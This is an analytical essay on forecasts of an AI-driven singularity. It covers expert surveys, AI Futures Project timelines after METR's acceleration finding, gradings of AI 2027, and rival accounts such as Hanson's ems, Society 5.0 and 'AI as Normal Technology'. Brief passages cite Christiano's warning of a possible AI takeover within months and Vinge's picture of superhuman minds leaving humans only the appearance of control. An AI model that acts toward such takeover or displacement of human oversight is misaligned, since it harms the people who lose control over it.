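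Interest rates rose and the pandemic boom in technology hiring ended over the same period, and both would hurt young programmers. The researchers partly addressed this by allowing for events that affected a whole firm, but firms that stop growing usually stop hiring beginners first. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations up to 2024. The average user in their study saved about 3% of working time. The two studies don't contradict each other, because entry-level hiring can fall while pay stays stable for people who already have jobs.

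National productivity shows no sign of a new growth mode. Output per hour in American business grew by about 2% a year from 2019 to 2024, compared with about 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Even a rise to 3% would only match the computer-driven revival of 1995 to 2004. Large gains may come after firms have reorganised, as they did with the electric dynamo. The productivity figures also end in 2024, before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

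The clearest effect of AI on national output so far comes from the spending to build it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. Imports of chips and servers offset part of this, and without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have encouraged other investment. This spending raises output during construction, whether or not the finished data centres make anyone else more productive.

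## Expert surveys and dated forecasts

Dating a singularity means extrapolating from tests, laboratory records and economic statistics that describe current AI, and people who know the same evidence arrive at very different years. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly pointed to the middle of the century. In November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, some of the best-known forecasters moved their dates to 2027.

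### What researchers expect

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which they asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The respondents gave even odds for some time between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence within another thirty years.

AI Impacts has since run larger surveys with a more demanding definition, asking when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received answers from 2,778 researchers in October of that year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives their combined forecast as a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continues without major disruption. A year earlier, 738 researchers had put the 50%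 date at 2060.

In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts also asked some respondents about a short version of the intelligence explosion argument. According to this argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 54% of these respondents thought there was at least an "about even chance" that the argument was broadly correct, and the rest considered it unlikely.

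The field was therefore split almost equally over Good's argument, even before ChatGPT came out. But the question was about a finite speed-up, on the assumption that AI already does the research. In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of machines outdoing people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty years. Many of these researchers apparently accepted the feedback loop but expected it to work slowly.

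In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, usually about politics or economics. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

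Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts and can revise them at any time, gave much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, more than three months before METR's report, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

### How the wording changes the date

The table shows what each group was forecasting.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Even odds by |
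|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | four groups, mostly AI researchers | most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | the same survey | every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
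| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | panel of experts | every mainly non-physical occupation, better than nine in ten professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | about 1,900 volunteers | a set of tests that includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | about 1,800 volunteers | an easier set of tests, all on a computer | August 2028 |

The two AI Impacts rows for 2023 are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could take over every occupation. Yet the researchers put the first milestone in 2047 and full automation of occupations in 2116, 69 years later. Perhaps they thought of benchmarks when asked about "every task" and of surgeons or nursery teachers when asked about "every occupation". Either way, the two answers don't reflect one settled belief about when AI will overtake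 people, so a report that quotes only 2047 or only 2116 is incomplete.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The first framing tends to produce earlier dates.

The expert panel's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by the 50% chance that it would then arrive before 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median would be later without the condition.

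None of these events is a singularity in any of its three senses. The closest is the feedback loop that AI Impacts asked about, but that question has no date.

### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the loop more directly. It says a company has a *superhuman AI researcher* when the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human team without any AI. The group's *automated coder* is a similar but earlier milestone for software engineering.

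The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, in significant part because the new model used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

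The early versions extrapolated METR's time horizon, which required guessing how long a task AI must complete before it can replace engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain why they came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds engineers up. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, since a factor of 1 means no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, and engineers work three times as fast. The August update changed the forecast dates only slightly.

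The large change came on 10 November. Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every member now considers 2027 likely, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

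METR's report was their biggest single reason. They translated it into a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress due to AI, and then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic publishes | late 2027 |
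| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also implied 2027, on the assumption that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

Several of these methods draw on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in the pace of its own progress. Forecasts based on OpenAI's figure would presumably have shifted much less.

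Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the full model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure makes sense if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but it is much less reliable if the model was wrong, because the remaining runs contain the same mistake. The group looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

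The results also depend heavily on research taste. In the median surviving run, AI already had the taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the tests described earlier, in which authors rejected the agents' attempts at their papers and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The simpler extrapolations rely less on this assumption and give later dates.

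### Christiano's six months and the sceptics

Paul Christiano's forecast was even more alarming, and surprising given his background. In 2018 he was the leading advocate of a gradual takeoff, and by November 2026 he was on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he saw "a reasonable chance", as Mother Jones quotes him, that within six months a disaster would kill a huge number of people or someone or something would overthrow the government. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

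Christiano did not give a number in that statement, and people use "a reasonable chance" for anything from perhaps 5% to 50%, so he will not have been wrong if May 2027 passes without a catastrophe. The warning therefore cannot be scored like a median date, but it may still be justified, because even a 5% chance of such a disaster would be worth acting on. It also does not contradict his earlier definition of a slow takeoff, which concerned how fast world output doubles, because a catastrophe could come before that doubling.

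Ajeya Cotra likewise said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, where "naively" means assuming that nothing interferes with the trend. Mother Jones calls the six-month scenario an outlier and reports that even most people in AI safety think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

Other writers doubted the short dates. Naam compared them with records of real work at OpenAI and Google, and found that the length of tasks AI could complete reliably had grown far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart implied. His evidence is good on reliability but weaker on whether AI can speed up its own development, since an unreliable assistant can still help researchers a great deal when they can discard bad results.

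Redwood Research's earlier *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei uses the term for systems that are cleverer than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. The piece gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, tries to state it precisely enough to check, and concludes that it is unlikely to come true. With only months left, Redwood's doubts look justified. In November 2026 Anthropic itself wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of its researchers.

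### The record of singularity dates

I. J. Good's forecast is the oldest here and the only one whose date has clearly passed. In 1965 he thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, and the machines of 2000 were far from ultraintelligent.

Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might be enough to fulfill his prediction. A range of 25 years is wide, but being right would still be a considerable achievement, because few researchers in 1993 worked on anything resembling today's systems.

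Ray Kurzweil's main forecasts are also unresolved. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, which requires a judge to mistake it for a person in conversation, and he expects the singularity in 2045. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. That is a pass by one standard, but Kurzweil's own bet on the test, with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, requires two-hour interviews.

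Ray Kurzweil's predictions about hardware can already be checked. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that matching a human brain takes 10^16 calculations a second, and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020, but a $699 graphics card from that year performed about 3 × 10^13 ordinary calculations a second. Per dollar, this was less than 1/200 of what he predicted, though the gap is smaller for the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, his prediction was about eight years too early.

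He was also wrong about how machine intelligence would be built, so part of the reasoning behind his 2029 date has failed even if the date proves right. He thought the best way was to scan the brain and copy its methods, and he expected an effective model of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In 2024, neuroscientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which is far smaller than a human's. Language models learned from text instead, and their developers did not need to understand how a brain works.

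Kurzweil himself graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade the same set, and they judged somewhat under half to be true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half to be plainly false. Volunteers make mistakes too, but the gap in the 2009 results is large enough to show that the choice of grader matters. Kurzweil published both sets of predictions in 1999, so the decline in accuracy from 2009 to 2019 is consistent with prediction getting harder further into the future.

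### Three gradings of AI 2027

Several people have checked *AI 2027* against events since it came out, partly because its authors included so many numbers.

| When | Who graded it | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | a forum writer | predictions for mid-2025 | about one month behind |
| Early 2026 | the scenario's authors | measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores and revenue | 65% of the predicted pace |
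| November 2026 | the scenario's authors | how much AI speeds up AI progress | five months ahead |

*Checking in on AI-2027* found that almost everything the scenario predicted would happen by August had happened by the end of September, and treated the delay as trivial. But the scenario had come out only in April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six. At that rate, the AI predicted to outdo every human researcher in September 2027 would arrive in early 2028. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would arrive around the end of 2028.

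The two gradings of the scenario differ so much mainly because they measure different things. In early 2026, benchmarks and data-centre construction were doing fairly well, while AI's contribution to speeding up research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November that contribution was furthest ahead of the scenario, and AI companies' revenue had also overtaken it. The research contribution is the most relevant measure for an intelligence explosion and also the hardest to observe, so its swing from far behind to well ahead within a year may partly reflect better measurement.

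The authors have openly acknowledged results that contradicted their forecasts. They also said from the start that the scenario was faster than their median expectation, so it would not have been a major failure if events had continued to lag behind it.

### Errors in both directions

Surveyed researchers have often underestimated AI progress, although overestimates are easier to remember. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, they predicted that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, in about 2050. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

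People close to the laboratories have made the same mistake. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Beating a forecast on mathematics is little evidence about when AI will be able to do jobs such as nursing, so researchers' dates for full automation are not necessarily too late as well. Competition papers have easily checked answers, and AI improves fastest at tasks of that kind. Full automation will come only when the most difficult occupations are automated too.

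Survey results also depend on who answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people at a conference on general AI gave a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, while a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 50%. People who attend such a conference are presumably more optimistic about the field's prospects. Low response rates may be a problem for the larger surveys. Only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, although most groups responded at similar rates.

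Small groups of forecasters have the opposite weakness. They study the question closely, but they read the same reports and comment on one another's drafts. For example, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Redwood's sceptical article. These comments improve the reasoning, but when several forecasters change their minds in the same week because of one document, their agreement is little more evidence than a single opinion.

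No group has a proven record on this kind of question. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly by predicting events a few months or a year away, which happen often enough to show who predicts them well. Building AI systems is a different skill from forecasting them, and no one has had an earlier intelligence explosion to practise on.

The next year should at least help show which of the two views is more accurate. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a fast view, with a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a slow view, with a 5% chance. If one is built that year, the weight on the fast view should rise from 50% to 93%. If not, it should fall to 24%. These figures apply only if the AI Futures Project's condition holds. If the companies slow down, as Amodei has proposed, the absence of such a system at the end of 2027 would be much weaker evidence against the people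 who predicted it.

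## The singularity compared with other accounts of what comes next

Knowing whether machines will outdo human researchers in 2027 or in 2047 would not reveal how people would live afterwards. Believers in a singularity have described at least three very different societies, which have little in common except that unaided people would no longer do the most important work. Other writers expect something milder to follow the information age, or nothing new at all.

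### Merged people, post-human minds and copied workers

In the most hopeful version of the singularity, people merge with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, which handle abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. AI would then extend each person's mind instead of competing with it, and by 2045 it would have made human intelligence millions of times greater. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. We are now in the fourth, in which humans build technology. The merger is the fifth, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computers.

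In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil had already described daily life in such a society. Robots the size of blood cells repair the body and reverse ageing, tabletop devices make almost any product from cheap materials, and everyone becomes wealthy. He expects inequality to shrink because a new technology starts out expensive and bad, then becomes good and nearly free. In 2005 this change took about ten years, and he thought it would take two or three by 2025. The pattern fits mobile phones well but not land or houses.

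The merger of human and machine intelligence is the weakest part of Ray Kurzweil's forecast. In 2005 he expected the nanotechnology it depends on to mature in the 2020s, but *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) moves this to the 2030s while leaving the singularity in 2045. Even if the technology arrives, the original brain would supply less than 0.1% of the merged mind's capacity, since Kurzweil expects the machine part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.

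Vinge wrote in 1993 that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and asked what fellow-feeling it could then have for the person it had once been. In his post-human era, minds copy and merge parts of themselves, so a "self" can grow or shrink to suit the task. Minds of roughly human ability might survive mainly as components of larger ones, some of them only processing signals. He considered human extinction possible, and thought the best that unaltered people could hope for was kind treatment, perhaps with the appearance of still being in charge.

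Vinge did not think anyone could describe the era after the singularity in much detail. One contributor to an online debate, collected in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, granted that people might be like ants beside superhuman minds, but still expected to draw some simple conclusions about how those minds would behave. The contributor suggested that Robin Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be an example.

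*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the most detailed account of what comes next. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer. The copy, an "em" (short for emulation), has the habits and skills of the original person. He applies ordinary economics, physics and social science to a world where such copies are cheap.

Copying transforms the labour market because a firm can train one em and make a million copies of it. Once about a thousand people have been scanned and their copies compete for jobs, wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting their hardware. Most of these wages go to a thousand "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one exceptionally productive person. Ems live in a few hot, crowded city-states, where cooling pipes fill about half the space. They work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience.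 Most are temporary copies that end or retire after a short task.

Humans earn no wages in this world and live at its margins on what they own. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that humans all have to retire quickly but are collectively rich. If the economy grows a thousandfold while the human share of wealth falls from 100% to 5%, humans together own fifty times as much as before. But a person who starts with no property gets none of this gain, and Hanson advises his readers to hold assets that do not depend on wages.

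He expects the em economy to double every few weeks and the whole era to last only a year or two. Growth would feel much slower to its workers, because a typical em runs at a thousand times human speed. If the economy doubles every three weeks, a typical em experiences about 57 years between doublings. That is about 1.2% growth a year, well below the world economy's current rate.

One of Hanson's starting assumptions already looks wrong. He thought that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but language models have advanced enormously while neuroscientists have only recently mapped the brain of a fly. Much of the social detail, including the clans, the marriages and the swearing at work, depends on the workers having human minds. His argument about wages, however, requires only that factories can produce workers cheaply and in any number.

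### Society 5.0 and the Intelligent Age

In *Society 5.0*, Japan's Cabinet Office describes a "human-centered society" as the fifth stage of society, after the hunting, farming, industrial and information stages. The cabinet adopted the idea in January 2016. Planners would build a "digital twin", or computer model, of every element of society, redesign the model, and then change the real element to match. A city could test a new bus network this way before buying any buses. Citizens are supposed to play the central role in the decisions.

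Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, developed the idea further in *Society 5.0* (2018), which calls the new stage an "Imagination Society". In this society, AI makes abilities available to everyone, much as the internet did with information. For example, once an AI system has learned to drive well, anyone can use that skill, not only good drivers. People then contribute the imagination to notice problems and think of solutions. Keidanren promises that this will free them from the pursuit of efficiency, pressure to conform, inequality, anxiety, and resource and environmental constraints.

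On inequality, the document states an intention, declaring that "we will make sure" wealth does not become concentrated. The same shared abilities could just as easily enrich whoever owns the AI that provides them. Society 5.0 is more a programme than a prediction, so if wealth did become concentrated, Keidanren could reply that Japan had not yet built Society 5.0.

The government has since changed its emphasis. The OECD's policy database entry *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026) says that Japan's newest science plan gives more weight to basic research, economic growth and economic security than to Society 5.0. At the March meeting that approved the plan, Prime Minister Takaichi described it as a way to make science a driver of growth, according to *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026).

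In July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office noted in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* that automated coding had made "AI creating AI" possible. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect it to begin this way. The plan treats the development as one of several reasons to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices faster, partly to make up for a shrinking workforce. It describes AI as something that "learns, thinks, and creates", but still calls for people to develop their creativity, critical thinking and judgement.

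Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, has announced two new stages, a fourth industrial revolution and "talent-ism". In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, he described digital, physical and biological technologies combining to bring changes of historic size, speed and scope. In an article that appears on GE's website as *The 4th Industrial Revolution*, he predicted that talent would matter more than capital in production, and that the job market would split into well-paid skilled work and badly paid unskilled work. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2016) quotes him as expecting talent-ism to replace capitalism.

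Eight years later, Schwab wrote in *The Intelligent Age* that the world had gone beyond an industrial shift and entered a new era driven by AI, quantum computing and blockchain. Industrial society took several generations to spread, so a new era declared after only eight years is probably a new label for the same change. Schwab also writes that the new era may bring more equality or deeper divisions, depending on how well countries cooperate. This is reasonable advice, but as a prediction it is compatible with almost any outcome.

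The claim about talent is easier to test. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but they also spend enormous sums on chips and power stations, so capital still matters. In the economic models of full automation, income moves towards the owners of machines, which is close to the opposite of talent-ism.

### Imagination and stories

Charlie Magee proposed an "Age of Imagination" in a 1993 essay, published the same year as Vinge's paper. He argued that the most successful groups in history were those with the best communication, in which more members had good information, could turn it into knowledge and action, and were free to share the result. Later writers use "Imagination Age" to mean a period in which creativity replaces analysis as the main source of economic value, because computers have made analysis cheap.

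Rolf Jensen, who directed the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, put emotion in the same position in *The Dream Society* (1999). He argued that once computers handle information, people will place more value on what machines cannot supply, and companies will compete through the stories they attach to their products. In his best example, Danish shoppers paid 15 to 20% more for eggs from free-range hens, although the eggs were much the same, because they were paying for a story about how the hens had lived.

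Brands, tourism and organic food suggest that Jensen described a real trend, but it is less clear that it amounts to a new kind of society. A farmer who uses a story about the hen to charge more for an egg is still selling an egg, and the premium is at most a fifth of the price.

### Slow growth and normal technology

The economist Robert Gordon expects no new stage. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine changed life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that can happen only once, such as bringing toilets indoors. Computers, in his view, mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work, which are a smaller part of life. He also named four forces that hold incomes back: rising inequality, stagnating education, an ageing population and public debt.

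Gordon forecast that from 2015 to 2040, American output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year and output per person by 0.8%. At that rate, output per person would take 87 years to double. He also bet Erik Brynjolfsson that productivity growth in American business would average no more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s. It was about 2% a year from 2019 to 2024, so he was slightly behind at the halfway point. An intelligence explosion would make him lose the bet by a wide margin, but so might an ordinary boom like that of the late 1990s.

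Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against a sudden transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed society a great deal. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, each of which moves at its own speed. A model can pass the bar exam within months of its release, but lawyers' daily work differs from the exam, so someone still has to build a legal product, show that it is safe, and persuade firms to reorganise around it.

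They argue that the speed of adoption depends mostly on how fast people and institutions can change. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine, because users and regulators want real-world evidence, which takes time to gather. They expect the process to last decades. Meanwhile, people's work would shift towards controlling AI, by specifying what it should do and checking the results, as factory work shifted from lifting things to operating machines.

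Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated the argument of "AI as Normal Technology" in a guide in September 2025, after some readers had taken "normal" to mean unimportant. Two months later they published a list of points on which they agreed with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until a much stronger form existed, and that this form would not be normal if it arrived and went into use soon. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether and when the stronger form will come.

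The slow adoption of AI by most businesses supports their view. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic does not refute it, since it concerns methods, which they accept can improve quickly. But it exposes the argument's main gap, which is that an AI company can use its own models for research without a regulator's approval or new customers, so slow adoption elsewhere does not slow this use much.

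### The accounts side by side

The table includes three of the older post-industrial writers for comparison. Most entries in the last column are inferences, because few of these authors specified what would prove them wrong.

| Account | Driving force | Scarce resource | What people do | Who holds power | Pace | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Ever cheaper computing | In the end, only matter and energy | Merge with AI | Merged people | Complete by 2045 | No working link between brains and the cloud by the 2040s |
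| Vinge | Superhuman minds | Unknown | Little that matters | Superhuman minds | Possibly days or months | Computing stalls because nobody can automate its design |
| Hanson | Cheap copies of human minds | Hardware, energy and cooling | Live on their property | Em clans and city-states | Output doubles every few weeks | Another kind of AI takes over the work first |
| Society 5.0 | Digital models of the physical world | Imagination | Find and solve problems | Citizens, with business in the lead | No date | Wealth keeps concentrating after AI is everywhere |
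| Schwab | AI combined with other technologies | Talent | Retrain for skilled work | Depends on cooperation | Already under way | Capital gains at the expense of talent |
| Magee | Better communication | Imagination | Turn information into ideas | The groups that communicate best | No date | Machines supply imagination cheaply |
| Jensen | Wealth and automated information work | Emotion and stories | Tell stories and care for others | Companies with the best stories | Under way since the 1990s | Buyers stop paying extra for human stories |
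| Gordon | Great inventions, mostly used up | Inventions of the same importance | Much the same as now | Not a main topic | About 1% a year | Decades of much faster productivity growth |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Adoption of AI by institutions | Human control and institutional change | Supervise AI | People and existing institutions | Decades | AI soon runs most high-stakes work without people |
| Bell | Theoretical knowledge | Expertise | Professional and service work | Politicians, advised by experts | Decades | Most jobs return to making goods |
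| Toffler | Computers and cheap communication | Useful information | Work at home and produce for themselves | Smaller, scattered groups | A few decades | Offices and markets keep their role |
| Masuda | Computers that amplify mental work | Shared knowledge | Pursue goals of their own | Voluntary communities | A few decades | A global network without a shared purpose |

Vinge is an exception, since he described what people would see if he were wrong. Computer hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design. Some machines would be very powerful, but they would never "wake up", and progress would end. Hardware kept improving, so this refutation has not happened. Gordon also gave exact figures, and his bet ends in 2029. Society 5.0 and the Intelligent Age are the hardest to refute, which is a weakness in a forecast but normal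 for a political programme.

### Is human creativity still scarce?

Apart from Gordon's, all the rival accounts that look beyond the information age keep some role for human imagination, talent, emotion or judgement, but in the singularity accounts no such role is permanent. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports an interview in which Kurzweil conceded that AI might trail the best humans for a few years in skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or finding deep new philosophical insights, but he expects it to surpass them after that.

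Creativity could lose its value even if only human minds had it. Hanson's ems are human minds that can be copied, and even the best of them, who are as exceptional as Olympic champions, earn little more than the rent on their hardware. A gifted designer commands a high fee today partly because there is only one of her. Schwab and Hanson both think that brain power is crucial to the economy, but Schwab thinks this makes talented people rich, while Hanson thinks it makes them worth copying until their labor is cheap.

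The Imagination Age can now be tested directly, because AI produces poems, pictures and research ideas. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, showed non-expert readers poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers correctly identified whether a person or ChatGPT had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and on average liked the imitations better. They may have preferred poems that were easier to understand. Imitating a famous poet's style also takes less imagination than creating a new one. But most paid creative work does not require a new style, and for this work the result is evidence against the theory.

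Generating research ideas is a harder test. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked over a hundred natural language processing researchers to propose ideas or to judge human and AI ideas without knowing their source. The judges rated the AI's ideas as more original than the experts'. In a second study, 43 researchers each spent more than a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Scores then fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

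The 2024 AI models were therefore better at producing ideas that sounded original than ideas that worked. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, where a proof shows whether an idea works, but AI agents still showed the older pattern in the 2026 tests on open-ended research projects.

Magee's premise fails in its simple form, because new text, images and ideas are now easy to produce. People are still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve months of work, so a narrower premise holds at present. But AI's judgement has been improving too, and most of the rival accounts give no reason why AI progress should stop before it reaches the ability they reserve for people.

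Jensen's account gives a reason human work could keep its value, if the account is about demand instead of ability. In a further experiment, Porter and Machery told some readers that a computer had written the poem, and those readers rated it lower, whoever had actually written it. Similarly, chess audiences still prefer to watch people play, although programs have beaten the world champion since 1997. If enough buyers care who made a thing, human work stays scarce however capable machines become. By Baumol's effect, human work could then take a growing share of spending as other goods get cheaper.

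Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason people may still be needed. A hospital or a court can require a person to answer for each decision, even when a machine makes better decisions. The Japanese plan also lists accountability for decisions among the things people may have to provide. Like the preference for human poets, this reason depends on what people want and permit, so it could still hold even if AI improves.

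Competition might push people to give up human approval, because a bank, an army or a company that stopped waiting for it would act faster than its rivals. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a compelling advantage that forbidding it only lets someone else get it first. Proponents of other accounts can answer that safety rules have survived competition in aviation and medicine, although a state can punish a firm that breaks such rules more easily than it can punish a foreign army. The largest difference between the singularity and the other accounts is therefore now mainly about whether people will keep paying for human work and insisting on human decisions when they have faster alternatives, rather than whether machines can imagine things.

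### Determinism, interests and salvation

Sociologists have long criticised *technological determinism*, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman's collection *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985) gave many examples of firms, states and users deciding which designs succeeded. This criticism applies readily to Kurzweil, who wrote that the wars and depressions of the twentieth century had no effect on the growth of information technology, and compared objections to new technologies to stones in a stream. His price data may support the first claim, but cheap computing does not determine whether people will accept robots in their brains.

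Vinge's version is more sociological, because he expected competition between governments and companies to keep progress going. The argument can be wrong, since competitors sometimes hold back. Governments have kept human cloning from becoming common, for instance, although cloning gives its users far less advantage than AI does. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run shows that a competitor can also slow down on its own. The delay was short, however, because the pressure to compete is strong.

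The rival accounts are also open to the criticism that they are deterministic. Keidanren calls Society 5.0 "inevitable" but tells readers a few pages later that its direction is up to them. Schwab says the change he describes has already begun, then asks everyone to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor are the least deterministic, since in their account institutions set the pace of change. However, they risk assuming that institutions will restrain a new technology because they restrained earlier ones.

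Critics also point out that predictions of a singularity raise the value of AI companies and sell books, but the people promoting rival accounts have interests too. Keidanren represents Japanese firms, and its report names business as the main player in the coming reforms. Schwab introduced the Intelligent Age in an article that also announced the theme of his organisation's next meeting in Davos. According to its full title, Jensen's book explains how the change will transform the reader's business. Sceptics also have something to sell, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book, *AI Snake Oil*.

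The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the most developed criticism of this type in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared the writings of Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and others with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, and found in both alienation from the present world, the expectation of a perfect new one, and purified bodies for living in it. He argued that these promises also brought prestige and funding to AI research. *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book in The American Scholar, remarks that Kurzweil capitalises "Singularity" as others capitalise "Rapture".

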